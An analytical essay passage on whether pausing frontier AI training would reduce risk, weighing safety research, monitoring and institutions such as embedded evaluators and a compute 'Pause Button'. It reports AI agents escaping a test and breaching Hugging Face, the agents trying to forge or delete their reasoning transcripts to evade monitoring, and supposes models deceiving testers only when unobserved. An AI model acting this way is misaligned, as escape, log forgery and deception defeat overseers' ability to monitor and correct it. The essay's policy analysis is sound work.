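Some of the time gained might be better spent on existing methods. After its agents broke out of a test in July 2026, OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system was not running at the time, and Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that this is different from a safeguard failing.

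This kind of monitoring has limits. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to forge or delete these transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. METR could not question the main model involved. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51, and concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals at any stage.

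A company can turn on a monitor without pausing training. A pause would help only if the engineers needed to do this would otherwise be busy with the next model. That seems plausible, but no one has measured it.

Safety work also continues at full speed in the meantime. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, based on a comparison of an automated system with the outsiders' results on biological weapons. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal had a deadline it could have missed.

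### No unit of risk

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls even measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Converting that success into a probability of catastrophe is harder still. Suppose a new method cuts the rate at which a model deceives its testers from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The danger might halve, or it might barely change if the remaining 2 per cent includes all the serious cases. It might also grow, if the model has learned to deceive people only when nobody appears to be checking.

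To choose between these, researchers would need to know how test failures relate to catastrophes, and they have no catastrophes to calibrate against. They therefore can't convert a score of 0.97, or a better lens, into Gan's learning rate. The studies show that researchers learn something by working on existing models, but not whether they learn fast enough for a particular pause to lower the risk.

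Belrose's claim would be easier to test. One group of researchers could spend a year with a fixed set of models while another got each new model as it appeared, and both groups' methods could then be tried on a model neither had seen. If the second group's methods worked much better, that would be a serious argument against a long pause. Research so far includes no such comparison, only separate projects with different aims and scores.

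### Institutions that would still be there afterwards

Governments and companies could also spend a pause building institutions, and the evidence here is more concrete because several already exist.

| Institution | Does it exist? | Is a pause needed to create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, at Anthropic, and in some form at OpenAI | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Yes | No |
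| US-China incident hotline | The White House has taken steps to set it up | No |
| State transparency laws | Yes, in California, New York and Illinois | No |
| Compute "Pause Button" | No, it is a proposal | No, an enforceable pause would need it first |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and reported by the end of November that evaluators had started work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI has "somewhat embedded evaluators". Lifland supports making embedded evaluators compulsory.

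These evaluators could make a later pause more credible, because they could tell from inside each company whether training had stopped. But Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so the company could presumably drop it, just as it could drop a promise to slow down.

Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated" similar steps for the whole industry, a word that suggests encouragement rather than a legal duty. He also applauds the steps the White House took around a state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about an escaped AI. But an agreement to pause would require each government to know whether the other was secretly training a model, and a hotline would not provide that information.

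The state laws require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Amodei now also wants compulsory testing, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Laws are harder to abandon than voluntary commitments, but they can also be undone. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law.

The most detailed design for enforcing a pause comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of the group works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Their "Pause Button" would control AI through chips in three ways:

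- Chips would have built-in limits, such as a cap on the number of calculations in a training run or a licence that must be renewed for the chip to keep working.
- A global registry would track chips from factory to data centre, and sellers would have to check who their customers were.
- Governments would limit production and exports.

They compare the system to income tax. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold money before paying wages, and auditors check afterwards. Similarly, a licence requirement could block a forbidden training run in advance, and inspecting computer logs could uncover one that got through.

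Any fixed limit on training compute would weaken as algorithms improve. The group mentions 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as a possible starting point. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.5 each year, two years later a developer could train an equally capable model with 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, well under the limit. The group therefore wants an expert panel to keep revising the limit. They accept that some mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

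All the existing institutions began without a pause, so the argument for needing one must be that it would make stronger institutions more likely. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. That could work, but the nuclear powers did not need a halt to testing to negotiate. A more modest use for a short pause might be to test, before a treaty depends on it, whether evaluators can tell that training has stopped.

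### If people decide the pause was pointless

Bostrom's worry that a premature pause would make people less willing to support a later one is hard to test. An opinion poll can measure support for a pause today, but not how that support would change after a pause that seemed to achieve nothing. Pollsters would have to question people before and after such a pause, and there has not yet been an industry-wide one.

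Earlier moratoria suggest that a disappointing pause can be followed by another, since governments halted both gain-of-function research and nuclear testing again. But something alarming or important had usually happened in between, such as a series of laboratory accidents or the end of the Cold War. Perhaps a failed pause does use up goodwill, and it takes a shock to restore it.

The 2023 open letter failed, but AI employees still signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. However, they had only seen a request for a pause fail, which is less discouraging than giving up six months of work for nothing.

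A pause would also be difficult to judge fairly. If a year passed without a catastrophe, supporters could credit the pause, while opponents could say there had never been any danger. Everyone would notice the delayed products and idle chips. Researchers would get more results from a pause now than in 2023, if Amodei is right about how much there is to study. But interesting papers could also keep a pause popular without reducing the risk.

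Companies could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand what they expected to achieve, with a date and a test they might fail, as Anthropic did for its safeguards against biological weapons. Because companies would then have a reason to pick easy targets, it would be better for the evaluators to choose the targets.
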